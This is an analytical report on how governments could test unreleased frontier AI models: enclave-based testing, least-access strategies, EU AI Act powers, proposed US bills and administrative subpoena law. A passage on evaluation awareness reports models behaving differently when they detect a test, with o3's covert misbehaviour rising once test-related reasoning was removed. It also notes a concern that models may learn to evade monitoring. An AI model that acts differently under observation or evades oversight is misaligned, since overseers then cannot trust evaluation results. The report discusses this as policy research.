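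Confidential computing reduces the need for either side to trust the other. Special hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is using it, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The protected area is called an enclave. A test would proceed as follows:

1. The developer and the agency agree on the program that will run and on the results that may leave the enclave.
2. The hardware issues a signed report, known as an attestation, that identifies the program it has loaded.
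3. Both sides check the report. The developer then releases the key to its encrypted weights, and the agency sends in its encrypted test questions.
4. The program runs the test, and a filter releases only the agreed results.

Tinfoil (2026), which sells this type of computing, describes a collaboration with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain to test models in this way. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would let testers read useful signals from inside a model without seeing its raw parameters. Tinfoil is describing its own product, and a proposed design is not evidence that the method works on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues expect that such tools will need to become more efficient at large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. The method also requires both sides to trust the chip maker.

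An attestation can identify the weights that ran in the enclave if the program computes a digital fingerprint of the file. Someone still has to compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the product on sale to confirm that the developer released the same weights.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks for all these arrangements, from theft of the model to login details that still work after the test has ended. It recommends giving testers only the access their task requires, and only for a limited time. The project, which Google supported, covers private evaluators but not government regulators. A developer may find it harder to refuse or cut off an agency with legal powers, so the framework does not settle how to control such an agency's access.

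### Choosing the least access: two examples

Suppose an agency wants to know whether an unreleased model could help a moderately skilled attacker break into a certain kind of industrial network. It builds a replica of the network with no outside connection and decides in advance how much help would count as serious. It then asks to query a version of the model without safeguards and to see the reasoning traces.

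If the model repeatedly gets into the replica, the agency has its answer and no reason to ask for more access. If the model fails, the testers read the traces for refusals, broken tools or signs of a poor effort, fix what they can and try again. If it still fails, they ask the developer to fine-tune it on the developer's own machines, using a few worked solutions to similar problems. After another failure, the agency can reasonably stop and report how hard it tried, without having needed activations or a copy of the weights.

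If the agency is worried about theft, it should ask for fine-tuning access from the start, because a thief with the weights could fine-tune the model. If the replica contains classified details, the test has to run on machines approved for classified information, but this does not mean that the testers need more access to the model.

Suppose the agency wants to know whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Asking the model is a poor method because the question itself signals a test, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. With queries alone, testers can compare the model's behaviour on the same task in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one. But the settings may differ in other ways that affect the result, and if the model behaves the same in both, it may have recognised both as tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that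 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 could tell a test from real use when prompted to do so.

A better experiment keeps the task the same and changes whether the model treats it as a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with the o3 model by editing its written reasoning. When they removed passages about possibly being in a test, o3's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers cannot make these edits through a standard API. Some models may also recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning, in which case testers need to read and steer the models' activations.

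A government can therefore justify requesting deep hosted access almost from the beginning to answer the second question, but it may need only queries to answer the first. Neither question requires it to obtain the weights.

### Would a copy make the government more independent?

A comparison of methods by Casper and colleagues supports the view that testers rarely need a copy of the weights. It lists the techniques that full white-box access allows, including gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internals and fine-tuning. A tester who can run any process on the model can use all of them without being able to copy the weights.

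It also requires a lot of equipment. An agency that wanted to fine-tune all the weights of a trillion-parameter model would typically need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the weights and the other values that training uses. That comes to 16 terabytes, or the memory of 200 Nvidia H100 chips, before the model processes any text. Some methods need less memory because they train only a small add-on. The agency could rent the chips, but the weights would then be stored in another company's data centre. Whether it rented or owned the chips, it would have to protect its copy from theft.

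The argument for giving the government a copy of the weights is that hosted testing makes it depend on the company it is testing. The developer chooses the version, runs the machines and decides how long the test lasts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists an eight-day assessment of GPT-5.5 by the biosecurity group SecureBio. A developer that sees the test questions could also train the model to pass them.

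A developer may also control what testers publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR understood the review as a check for secrets and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

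With a copy of the weights, the agency could test on its own schedule and keep its questions secret. But the copy would not show whether the developer had handed over the same model it planned to release. Much of the relevant evidence, such as monitoring logs and reports of past incidents, is also not in the weights, so an agency without those records would still depend on the developer's account. METR, for example, worries that further training may teach models to evade a company's monitoring, and says outsiders cannot rule this out without deep access to internal systems.

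Other reforms deal with the dependence more directly. Apollo Research proposes that outside testers get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks meant to withstand deception. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres assess models under Executive Order 14409. These centres already have technical staff and secure facilities, and they do not rely on developers for money. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to its members.

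A jointly controlled facility with enough time for testing, sealed test questions and a fingerprint check at release would solve most of the problems that giving the government a copy of the weights would solve. The government has the strongest case for a copy when it has reason to think that a developer is deceiving its testers, or when it has to run secret tests for months on its own classified systems. Neither condition applies to a routine test before release.

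## Does any law expressly give a government access to unreleased models?

The European Union's AI Act expressly lets a regulator demand access to general-purpose AI models, but mainly after a developer has put them on the European market. No U.S. federal statute gives an agency an equivalent power. Several proposals in Congress would require testing by the government or by licensed outsiders, and one would let the Energy Department demand the weights.

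### The EU AI Act

The Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

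Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation covers the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process and the results of adversarial tests. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

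Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do this when the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may then request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

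Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A developer that refuses access faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a building and copy the files, so a developer willing to pay the fine could still withhold its model.

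Article 78 requires the Commission to respect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary, secure it against cyberattack and delete it once it is no longer needed. But the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality arrangements, which could worry a developer that has given the Commission deep access.

### Does "source code" include weights?

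Article 92 does not mention weights, and the term "source code" does not ordinarily include them. The Act refers to weights separately elsewhere. Article 53 exempts some open models from certain duties if their developers publish the "parameters, including the weights". Annex VII, on high-risk AI systems, lets an outside assessor examine a trained model and its relevant parameters once other ways of checking it have failed. A developer could argue that lawmakers would have mentioned weights or parameters in Article 92 if they had meant to include them.

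The Commission could reasonably argue that it can request access to weights. Source code is only an example of the "further appropriate technical means" it can request, and the purpose of the access is to evaluate the model. If an evaluation required fine-tuning the model or studying its activations, access to the weights on the developer's machines would be an appropriate means.

A demand for a full copy would be harder to defend. Article 92 provides for access to a model, which is less than possession of it, and Article 78 limits officials to what is strictly necessary. Since testers rarely need a copy, the better reading is that the Commission can require in-depth testing of a hosted model but would need an unusual reason to demand the weights. No court has ruled on this. The Act requires the Commission to adopt implementing rules for evaluations, which could specify the technical arrangements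 but could not expand the Commission's power.

### Models that are not yet on the market

Under Article 2(8), the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. The Commission would so have a weak case for demanding access to a checkpoint that a developer was still training and had never sold.

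But a model can be on the EU market before the public can use it. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, for distribution or use, whether or not anyone pays. A developer that gave a few banks in the EU early access might therefore have placed its model on the market. It could avoid this by limiting early access to customers outside the EU.

The Act is less clear about models used internally. Under its preamble, a model counts as being on the market when its developer supplies a product or service that contains it, with an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps a company's researchers would probably fall within the exception, but one that helps run a service for European customers might not.

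The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 may offer another way to reach unreleased versions. Under them, a model's life begins with its main training run and includes later development by the same company. On this reading, an unreleased update to a model already on sale is part of a model that the Commission can evaluate. A developer would argue that Article 2(8) protects the update until it is released. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the developer's argument is strongest when the update differs greatly from the product on sale.

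The Commission may have good information about an unreleased model even where it cannot test the model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, and it can learn this before training ends. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time they release it.

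### State laws and the British example

American states have so far required AI developers to disclose information, but not to give the government access to their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers to publish a framework and report incidents. Neither law requires a developer to hand over weights or let officials test a model.

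The United Kingdom has no statute that compels access to frontier models either, and UK AISI relies on agreements with developers. But the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to test or demonstrate its systems, including its algorithms, while Ofcom views the results remotely. Lawmakers could adapt this power to cover frontier models. Fines for breaching the Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

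A similar law for AI could require a developer to run a specified test on an unreleased model while officials watched. The weights would stay with the developer, but officials would have to check that the developer had loaded the right model and run the test properly. Ofcom could not readily use its power this way, because the Act concerns the safety of social media, search and similar services, and Ofcom can require only information it needs for that work.

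### Five American proposals

Lawmakers and one developer have drafted several bills on testing frontier models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the first, S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They followed it in July with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

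In November, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, whose main terms MeriTalk reports. Anthropic had already circulated its own draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces that draft to a policy framework Anthropic published in June, which is also the source of the size thresholds in the table.

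| Proposal | Who must comply | What access | When | Who tests | Penalty | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Weights, code, training data and design details, on request | No fixed date, but a developer that has not complied cannot release | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | At least $1 million a day | Developer receives a report of the results; no confidentiality clause |
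| American AI Security Act | Developers of "covered" foundation models | Access to the model; information on training, safety tests and release plans | Before first release or after a substantial change; 30 days, plus a possible 30 | NSA | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Developer may release if the government misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | For verification, developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Continuing, with a report at least every six months | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Security rules, redactions and exemption from public-records requests |
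| Great American AI Act | For verification, developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Twice a year, or more often if CAISI requires it | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching the transparency rules | Security rules, limits on access and confidentiality |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Evaluation by outsiders; no direct government access reported | Periodically | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Not reported | Only a federal judge can halt a model |

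### What the government could demand

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the only one of the five known to name model weights among the things an official can demand. The energy secretary could request materials "necessary to carry out the program", with model weights listed as an example. A developer might argue that hosted testing makes a copy unnecessary. But the program would include classified testing, and the secretary could argue that a classified network needs its own copy. The bill does not say where the department would store the weights, how long it could keep them or who else could see them. Other federal laws on trade secrets would still apply, but a bill that creates a collection of the most valuable AI models should contain its own security rules.

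Its fines have no upper limit. At the minimum rate, a developer that refused to comply for a year would owe $365 million, which a very large company could afford. The ban on release would probably put more pressure on such a company.

The bill would not let the department reject a dangerous model. A developer would comply by taking part in the program and supplying what the secretary requests, so it could lawfully release a model with alarming test results. The department would report the risks to the developer and use its findings to advise Congress on permanent rules. It would have to consider "potential nationalization" as one of the options. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

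MIRI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The criticism is largely right, because the bill's ban applies only to release outside the company. However, the duty to answer the secretary's requests is separate from the ban, and the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run. The secretary could therefore argue for access to an unreleased model. A developer could object that the bill does not cover a system until its training has passed 10^26 calculations, which would exclude early checkpoints.

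The American AI Security Act deals more directly with the period before release. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider test than the cyber-only threshold of Executive Order 14409. The time limits protect developers from indefinite delay, but they could also encourage a company to answer questions slowly, unless the regulations pause them while the NSA waits. A duty to give "access" would not by itself establish whether the NSA could copy the weights. The Commerce Department, which would write the regulations, might have to decide, and a developer could then dispute whether Congress had authorised the department to require weight transfer.

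### Access for private verifiers

The two Obernolte-Trahan texts give access to private organisations instead of federal testers. Both require developers to give a verifier access to their "systems" as far as reasonably necessary, but neither access clause mentions weights. The Great American AI Act defines an AI model as a set of parameter values or weights, but its access clause does not use the word "model". A verifier could argue that a system includes its model, and that judging the developer's safeguards requires fine-tuning the model. The developer could probably insist that the work stay on its own machines, since both texts allow reasonable security rules. The June draft also allowed "access limitations", but the FRONTIER Act's verification section drops those words, which slightly strengthens the verifier's position.

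Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department and the attorney general could demand the full verification report and its supporting materials, and the department could order extra assessments to reproduce a finding. The supporting materials would clearly include test logs but probably not weights that had never left the developer's machines, so such a demand would be a poor way to obtain a copy of the weights.

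The verification duty also covers risks from internal use, so it could apply to a model that the developer never intended to sell. But the FRONTIER Act does not require a verifier to approve, or even examine, each new model before release, so a developer could release one between two reports. The duty would not begin until a year after the department had licensed the first verifier able to do the work.

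CAISI would gain little power to demand models under the June draft. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget, and direct it to evaluate American AI systems. But CAISI would work from verifiers' reports and from public or voluntarily provided information. The draft would also bar any government from using information a company gave CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity. This restriction might persuade companies to share more, but it is hard to reconcile with another clause, which directs CAISI to refer problems found in audits to the attorney general.

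### Powers to stop a model

Some of the proposals would give officials more power to stop a model than to examine it. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until the secretary issued a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could lead to ten years in prison.

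The Act would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not then restrict a model for that reason with an export letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, though it might claim a different purpose. The clause would not prevent an agency from demanding access under another law.

Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold but would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model, CNA reports. Court review would protect developers from arbitrary orders but might be too slow in an emergency. Baker Botts observes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused damage on that scale, so officials would have to rely on predictions. A judge might demand evidence that officials could get only through close access to the model. The separate AI Kill Switch Act would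 let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous models shut down or slowed, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

### Who should run the tests?

Hawley and Blumenthal say industry-led evaluations are no longer enough. In September 2026 they asked congressional leaders for a vote, citing AI agents that had hacked into public systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Gottheimer accepts that private testers can help developers but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is persuasive for tests that use secret intelligence about weapons, but less so for tests of whether a model deceives its developer, which mainly require technical skill and deep access.

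One argument for private verifiers is that CAISI is small and licensed organisations could add to its capacity. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who thinks it would be riskier to do without them. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen says in the same article that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Verifiers would also depend on fees from the companies they examine. To address this, the FRONTIER Act sets rules on conflicts of interest and lets the department revoke a verifier's licence.

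The federal proposals also divide people who want more regulation. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes a Democratic supporter, Scott Peters, who prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". But the Act would stop states from requiring developers to give auditors access to their models or weights for work on catastrophic risk, without giving federal officials a clear right to the weights. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the earlier draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

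Other opponents object to strict regulation altogether. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that Congress should not smother American innovation, and President Trump has dismissed warnings of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models. They had not settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

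### After January 2027

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Members can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it receives a new number and has to go through committee again. The deadline does not affect discussion drafts and company proposals, which have no formal status.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would still need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 Senate votes if every senator voted, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans.

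Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues write that the new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Those audits could bring verifiers closer to unreleased models, because a developer may use such systems internally long before selling them.

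## Can a US agency subpoena model weights?

Without a testing statute, an agency seeking weights from an unwilling developer would have to use a subpoena power that Congress created for another purpose. Several agencies have powers broad enough to try this. They could plausibly demand weights as evidence of a suspected violation, but they would struggle to use subpoenas to test every new model before release. No court is known to have ruled on a subpoena for a frontier model's weights, so lawyers have to argue by analogy to cases about wage records, salt prices and tax returns.

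### Which agencies have the power?

CAISI appears to have no subpoena power of its own. Its parent, NIST, does research and sets standards, and NIST's governing statute gives it no general power to demand evidence. In 2002, after the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress gave NIST subpoena power, but only for investigating building failures. The NSA decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, but it also seems to lack a general subpoena power. CISA can use subpoenas only to identify the owners of vulnerable computer systems and to obtain details of cyber incidents that companies failed to report.

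The officials who could plausibly subpoena a developer have other jobs:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates unfair competition and deceptive claims, which could include false claims about a model's safeguards.
- The Justice Department's Antitrust Division issues civil investigative demands, which are administrative subpoenas under another name, when it suspects a breach of competition law.
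- The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security subpoenas records to enforce export controls.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission subpoenas records from companies that may have misled investors.
- An inspector general, who investigates fraud and waste in a federal agency's work, can subpoena a developer that sells to the agency.
- The president can demand information and inspect property under the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically.

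The FTC has the widest choice of tools. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order a company to write a special report, even if it does not suspect a violation. Section 20 lets it demand documents, objects, written answers and testimony. In *United States v. St. Regis Paper Company* (1960), a federal trial court in New York found no limiting words in section 6(b). In January 2024, the FTC sent section 6(b) orders about investments in AI developers to Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies. In September 2025, it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies. Neither inquiry is known to have sought weights.

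When the Antitrust Division demands documents, it must describe the suspected conduct, the law that applies and the classes of documents it wants, as the Michigan Law Review note *Antitrust Civil Process Act* explains. The recipient can ask a court to modify the demand or set it aside.

Each agency can use its power only for its own statutory purposes. The FTC could not demand a model simply because CAISI wanted to test it. But if the FTC were investigating a developer's claims about its safeguards, it could ask CAISI's engineers for technical help.

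### Are weights a record or a product?

The statutes differ in how they describe what officials may demand. The antitrust statute covers "documentary material", which it defines by listing items such as books, reports and charts. Export officials can subpoena "books, records, and other writings". Under section 20, the FTC can demand "tangible things" as well as documents. An inspector general can demand data in any medium, including electronically stored information.

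An agency would argue that a weights file is electronically stored information. The rules for federal civil lawsuits define that term to include data from which someone can obtain information, even if the company must first translate it into a usable form. An engineer can obtain a lot of information from weights by running the model.

The agency could also cite *Yates v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that undersized fish a fisherman had thrown overboard to hide from inspectors were not "tangible objects" under a law against destroying evidence. Four of the justices read the phrase as covering objects used to record or preserve information, which much more easily covers a drive containing model weights.

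A developer would reply that the weights are its product rather than a record of its business. It could cite *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which two salt producers refused to file special reports on whether they were obeying an order about their pricing. One of them warned that if the FTC won, it could require car companies to include automobiles in their reports. The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC but said the agency's power to demand reports did not extend nearly that far.

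The automobile example is a good argument against using section 6(b) to obtain weights, since a copy of a model is not a report in any ordinary sense. It is weaker against section 20, because Congress has since added "tangible things" to what the FTC can demand under that section. The FTC and the inspectors general therefore have a good case that their statutes cover weights. The antitrust and export agencies would have to argue that a file of numbers is a "document" or a "writing", an argument that could succeed but is less certain.

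### Does a power to obtain the file include a power to test it?

An agency that lawfully holds evidence can normally use whatever expertise it has to examine it, such as having accountants recalculate ledgers or chemists analyse samples. The Supreme Court held in Morton Salt that the FTC could use reports it had ordered for any purpose within its duties. On this reasoning, running a model is just how an agency examines a weights file.

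The developer's best objection is that a test produces information that did not exist before and gives the agency a working product. Civil court rules have expressly allowed parties to test and sample each other's electronic files since 2006, but those rules don't govern agency investigations. The FTC adopted similar language in its investigative rules in 2012. But an agency cannot expand its statutory power by writing a rule, and the FTC was mainly concerned with checking how companies searched their files.

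Hosted testing is much less risky for the developer than handing over a copy, but it fits the wording of a subpoena statute less well. Copying a file counts as producing something, while hosting government testers requires a company to supply chips, staff and a secure connection for days or weeks. When Congress wants officials to inspect a business as well as demand its records, it usually grants the power to inspect separately, as it did for wage inspectors in the Fair Labor Standards Act. Physical entry raises separate Fourth Amendment questions.

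An agency could avoid much of this difficulty by demanding the weights and offering to accept hosted testing instead. The developer would have a strong reason to agree, and if it did, a court would not have to decide whether the agency could have required hosted testing.

### Why an agency does not need probable cause

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. To search a company's offices, police normally need a warrant and probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. An agency needs much less to enforce a subpoena.

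The main reason appears in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). Two newspaper publishers had refused to give a federal wage administrator the records he needed to determine whether the wage laws applied to them and whether they were complying. The Supreme Court distinguished an actual search, in which officers enter a building and go through the papers inside, from an order to produce specified records. No officer had tried to enter the publishers' premises against their will, and the publishers could take their objections to a judge before handing anything over.

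The Court held that a judge can enforce such an order without probable cause if the judge finds that Congress authorised the investigation, that Congress had the power to do so, and that the documents are relevant. The agency must also specify the documents adequately without asking for too many.

Courts still use the test as *Morton Salt* condensed it. The investigation must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate because it suspects the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a case mainly about a fire inspector who wanted to enter a locked warehouse, the Court added that a subpoena must be limited enough that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome.

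*United States v. Powell* (1964) sets out what the IRS must show when it demands records, and courts have applied similar requirements to other agencies. The investigation must have a legitimate purpose, and the material must be relevant to that purpose. The agency must not already have the material, and it must have followed its own procedures. A judge can also refuse to enforce a demand made in bad faith, such as one meant to harass the recipient or pressure it to settle another dispute.

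The bad-faith rule could help a developer that was already fighting the government over a contract or an export licence, but the developer would need more than suspicion. In *United States v. Clarke* (2014), the Court allowed a recipient to question officials about their motives only if it could point to specific facts that plausibly suggested bad faith.

Under this standard, an agency can demand evidence about a model before anything has gone wrong, but it must be looking for a violation of a law it enforces. Most of those laws regulate what a company sells, claims or exports, so the agency has little to investigate if a developer has not sold, exported or made claims about a new model.

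The FTC could investigate whether a developer trained the model on data it had collected deceptively, and the weights might be evidence even if no one outside the company had used them. Export officials could investigate whether foreign employees had obtained the weights without a licence, but access logs would show this, and a copy of the weights would add almost nothing.

### How a developer resists before complying

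A developer that wants to challenge a subpoena normally begins with the agency. The recipient of an FTC demand, for example, can negotiate with staff and then ask the commission to limit or cancel it, usually within 20 days. A developer that skips this step can lose the right to object later. The salt companies in Morton Salt could not challenge the breadth of the FTC's order because they had never asked the agency to narrow it.

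If the agency insists, the developer can refuse and wait for the agency to go to a federal district court, where the judge can order full compliance, narrow the demand or reject it. A developer that disobeys the judge's order risks punishment for contempt. Section 6(b) orders are riskier to ignore because daily penalties can build up before the court decides the case. However, the penalty was $100 a day in 1950 and is now several hundred dollars, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

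A district judge's decision on whether to enforce an agency subpoena usually stands on appeal. In *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sought personal details from a grocery distributor about workers who had taken a strength test. A district judge refused to order the company to supply them, but an appeals court reconsidered the question afresh and reversed him. The Supreme Court held that appeals courts should overturn such decisions only for an abuse of discretion, because relevance and burden depend on the facts of each case. A developer therefore has to use the first hearing to present its technical evidence about the risk of leaks and the alternatives to handing over the weights.

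The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the chance to refuse protects many people in practice. Subpoenas typically command compliance, set a deadline and threaten contempt, so recipients tend to comply. Yet the federal government said in a Supreme Court brief, which Cato quotes, that Congress had "left recipients free to refuse compliance until courts order otherwise." A frontier developer has the lawyers to refuse, but it may still prefer to comply, for the same reasons that voluntary agreements are hard to decline.

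### When copying is cheap but a leak would be ruinous

Courts usually measure the burden of a subpoena by the time and money it takes to find, review and copy the material. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a demand was unduly burdensome only if it threatened to disrupt or seriously hinder the company's normal operations. A demand for one set of weights is a light burden by that standard, because copying the file costs little and no one has to review it for privileged emails.

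The developer's main concern is that the copy could leak after it is handed over. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $10 billion, and giving the agency a copy would raise the chance of a leak by one percentage point. The expected loss would be $100 million, compared with a few hundred dollars to make the copy.

A judge could accept the risk of a leak as a burden, since the Fourth Amendment requires the whole demand to be reasonable. But courts generally presume that agencies will protect confidential material, and they tend to add safeguards instead of refusing enforcement. The risk is therefore more likely to affect how the agency examines the weights than whether it can. A judge might limit the agency to an encrypted copy, a secure room or hosted testing. This doesn't settle whether trade secret status gives the developer any further right to refuse.

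### Two demands compared

Suppose a developer announces in January that its models will not help anyone break into computer systems. In October, an agent running the developer's newest model, Model A, breaks into a supplier's database. Only a few partner companies can use Model A, so it counts as unreleased. The FTC opens an investigation into whether the January announcement was deceptive.

The agency's staff draft two demands. The first is for every checkpoint the developer has saved since January, a total of 300, each with two terabytes of weights. The second is for two weeks of hosted testing of the version of Model A involved in the break-in.

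| Element | Every checkpoint since January | Hosted testing of Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The FTC may investigate deception and can demand files | The purpose is equally valid, but the statute does not clearly require a company to host tests |
| Relevance | Most checkpoints have no known connection with the break-in | The tests bear directly on whether the safeguards worked as announced |
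| Definiteness | The dates are clear, but "checkpoint" could mean the weights or the full saved state | The demand names one version, a purpose and a time limit |
| Burden | The developer must copy 600 terabytes, and any copy could leak | The developer supplies machines and staff for two weeks but keeps the weights |
| Material the FTC already has | None | None, though the developer may offer its own test results first |

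The first demand is weakest on relevance. In *FTC v. American Tobacco Co.* (1924), the Supreme Court refused to let the FTC call for all of a company's documents to see whether any contained evidence. The agency had to show some reason to think they did. Courts have since become more tolerant of broad investigations. Later decisions cite *Adams v. FTC* (1961), a federal appeals court decision from the Eighth Circuit, for the rule that breadth alone does not defeat a subpoena for relevant material.

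The volume of data would not be grounds for refusing either, because the developer could send 600 terabytes over a 10-gigabit connection in less than six days. But the FTC would have to explain what an unfinished checkpoint from February could reveal about a break-in by a different version in October. A judge would probably narrow the demand to the version involved, and perhaps a few earlier ones if the FTC wanted to know when the developer first had reason to doubt its safeguards.

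The second demand easily passes the Fourth Amendment test, but the developer could still argue that the FTC Act does not authorise it. The FTC would do better to demand the weights of that one version, along with the incident logs and existing test results, and to offer hosted testing as an alternative.

### Making a model that does not yet exist

A subpoena normally requires a company to produce what it has, not to make something new. Congress has made exceptions for written work, such as the reports and written answers that the FTC can require. But an order to write a report is very unlike an order to build a different product.

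The distinction between handing over an existing file and creating a new one matters because testers often want a version of the model without safeguards. If the developer already has one for its own testing, the agency can argue that it is an existing file. If the safeguard is a separate classifier, turning it off requires a change of settings, which a judge might treat as part of producing the model in usable form. If no unprotected version exists, engineers would have to train one, which is compelled creation.

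The best-known dispute over compelled creation began after a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed delays between attempts. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these obstacles so the FBI could try passcodes quickly by computer.

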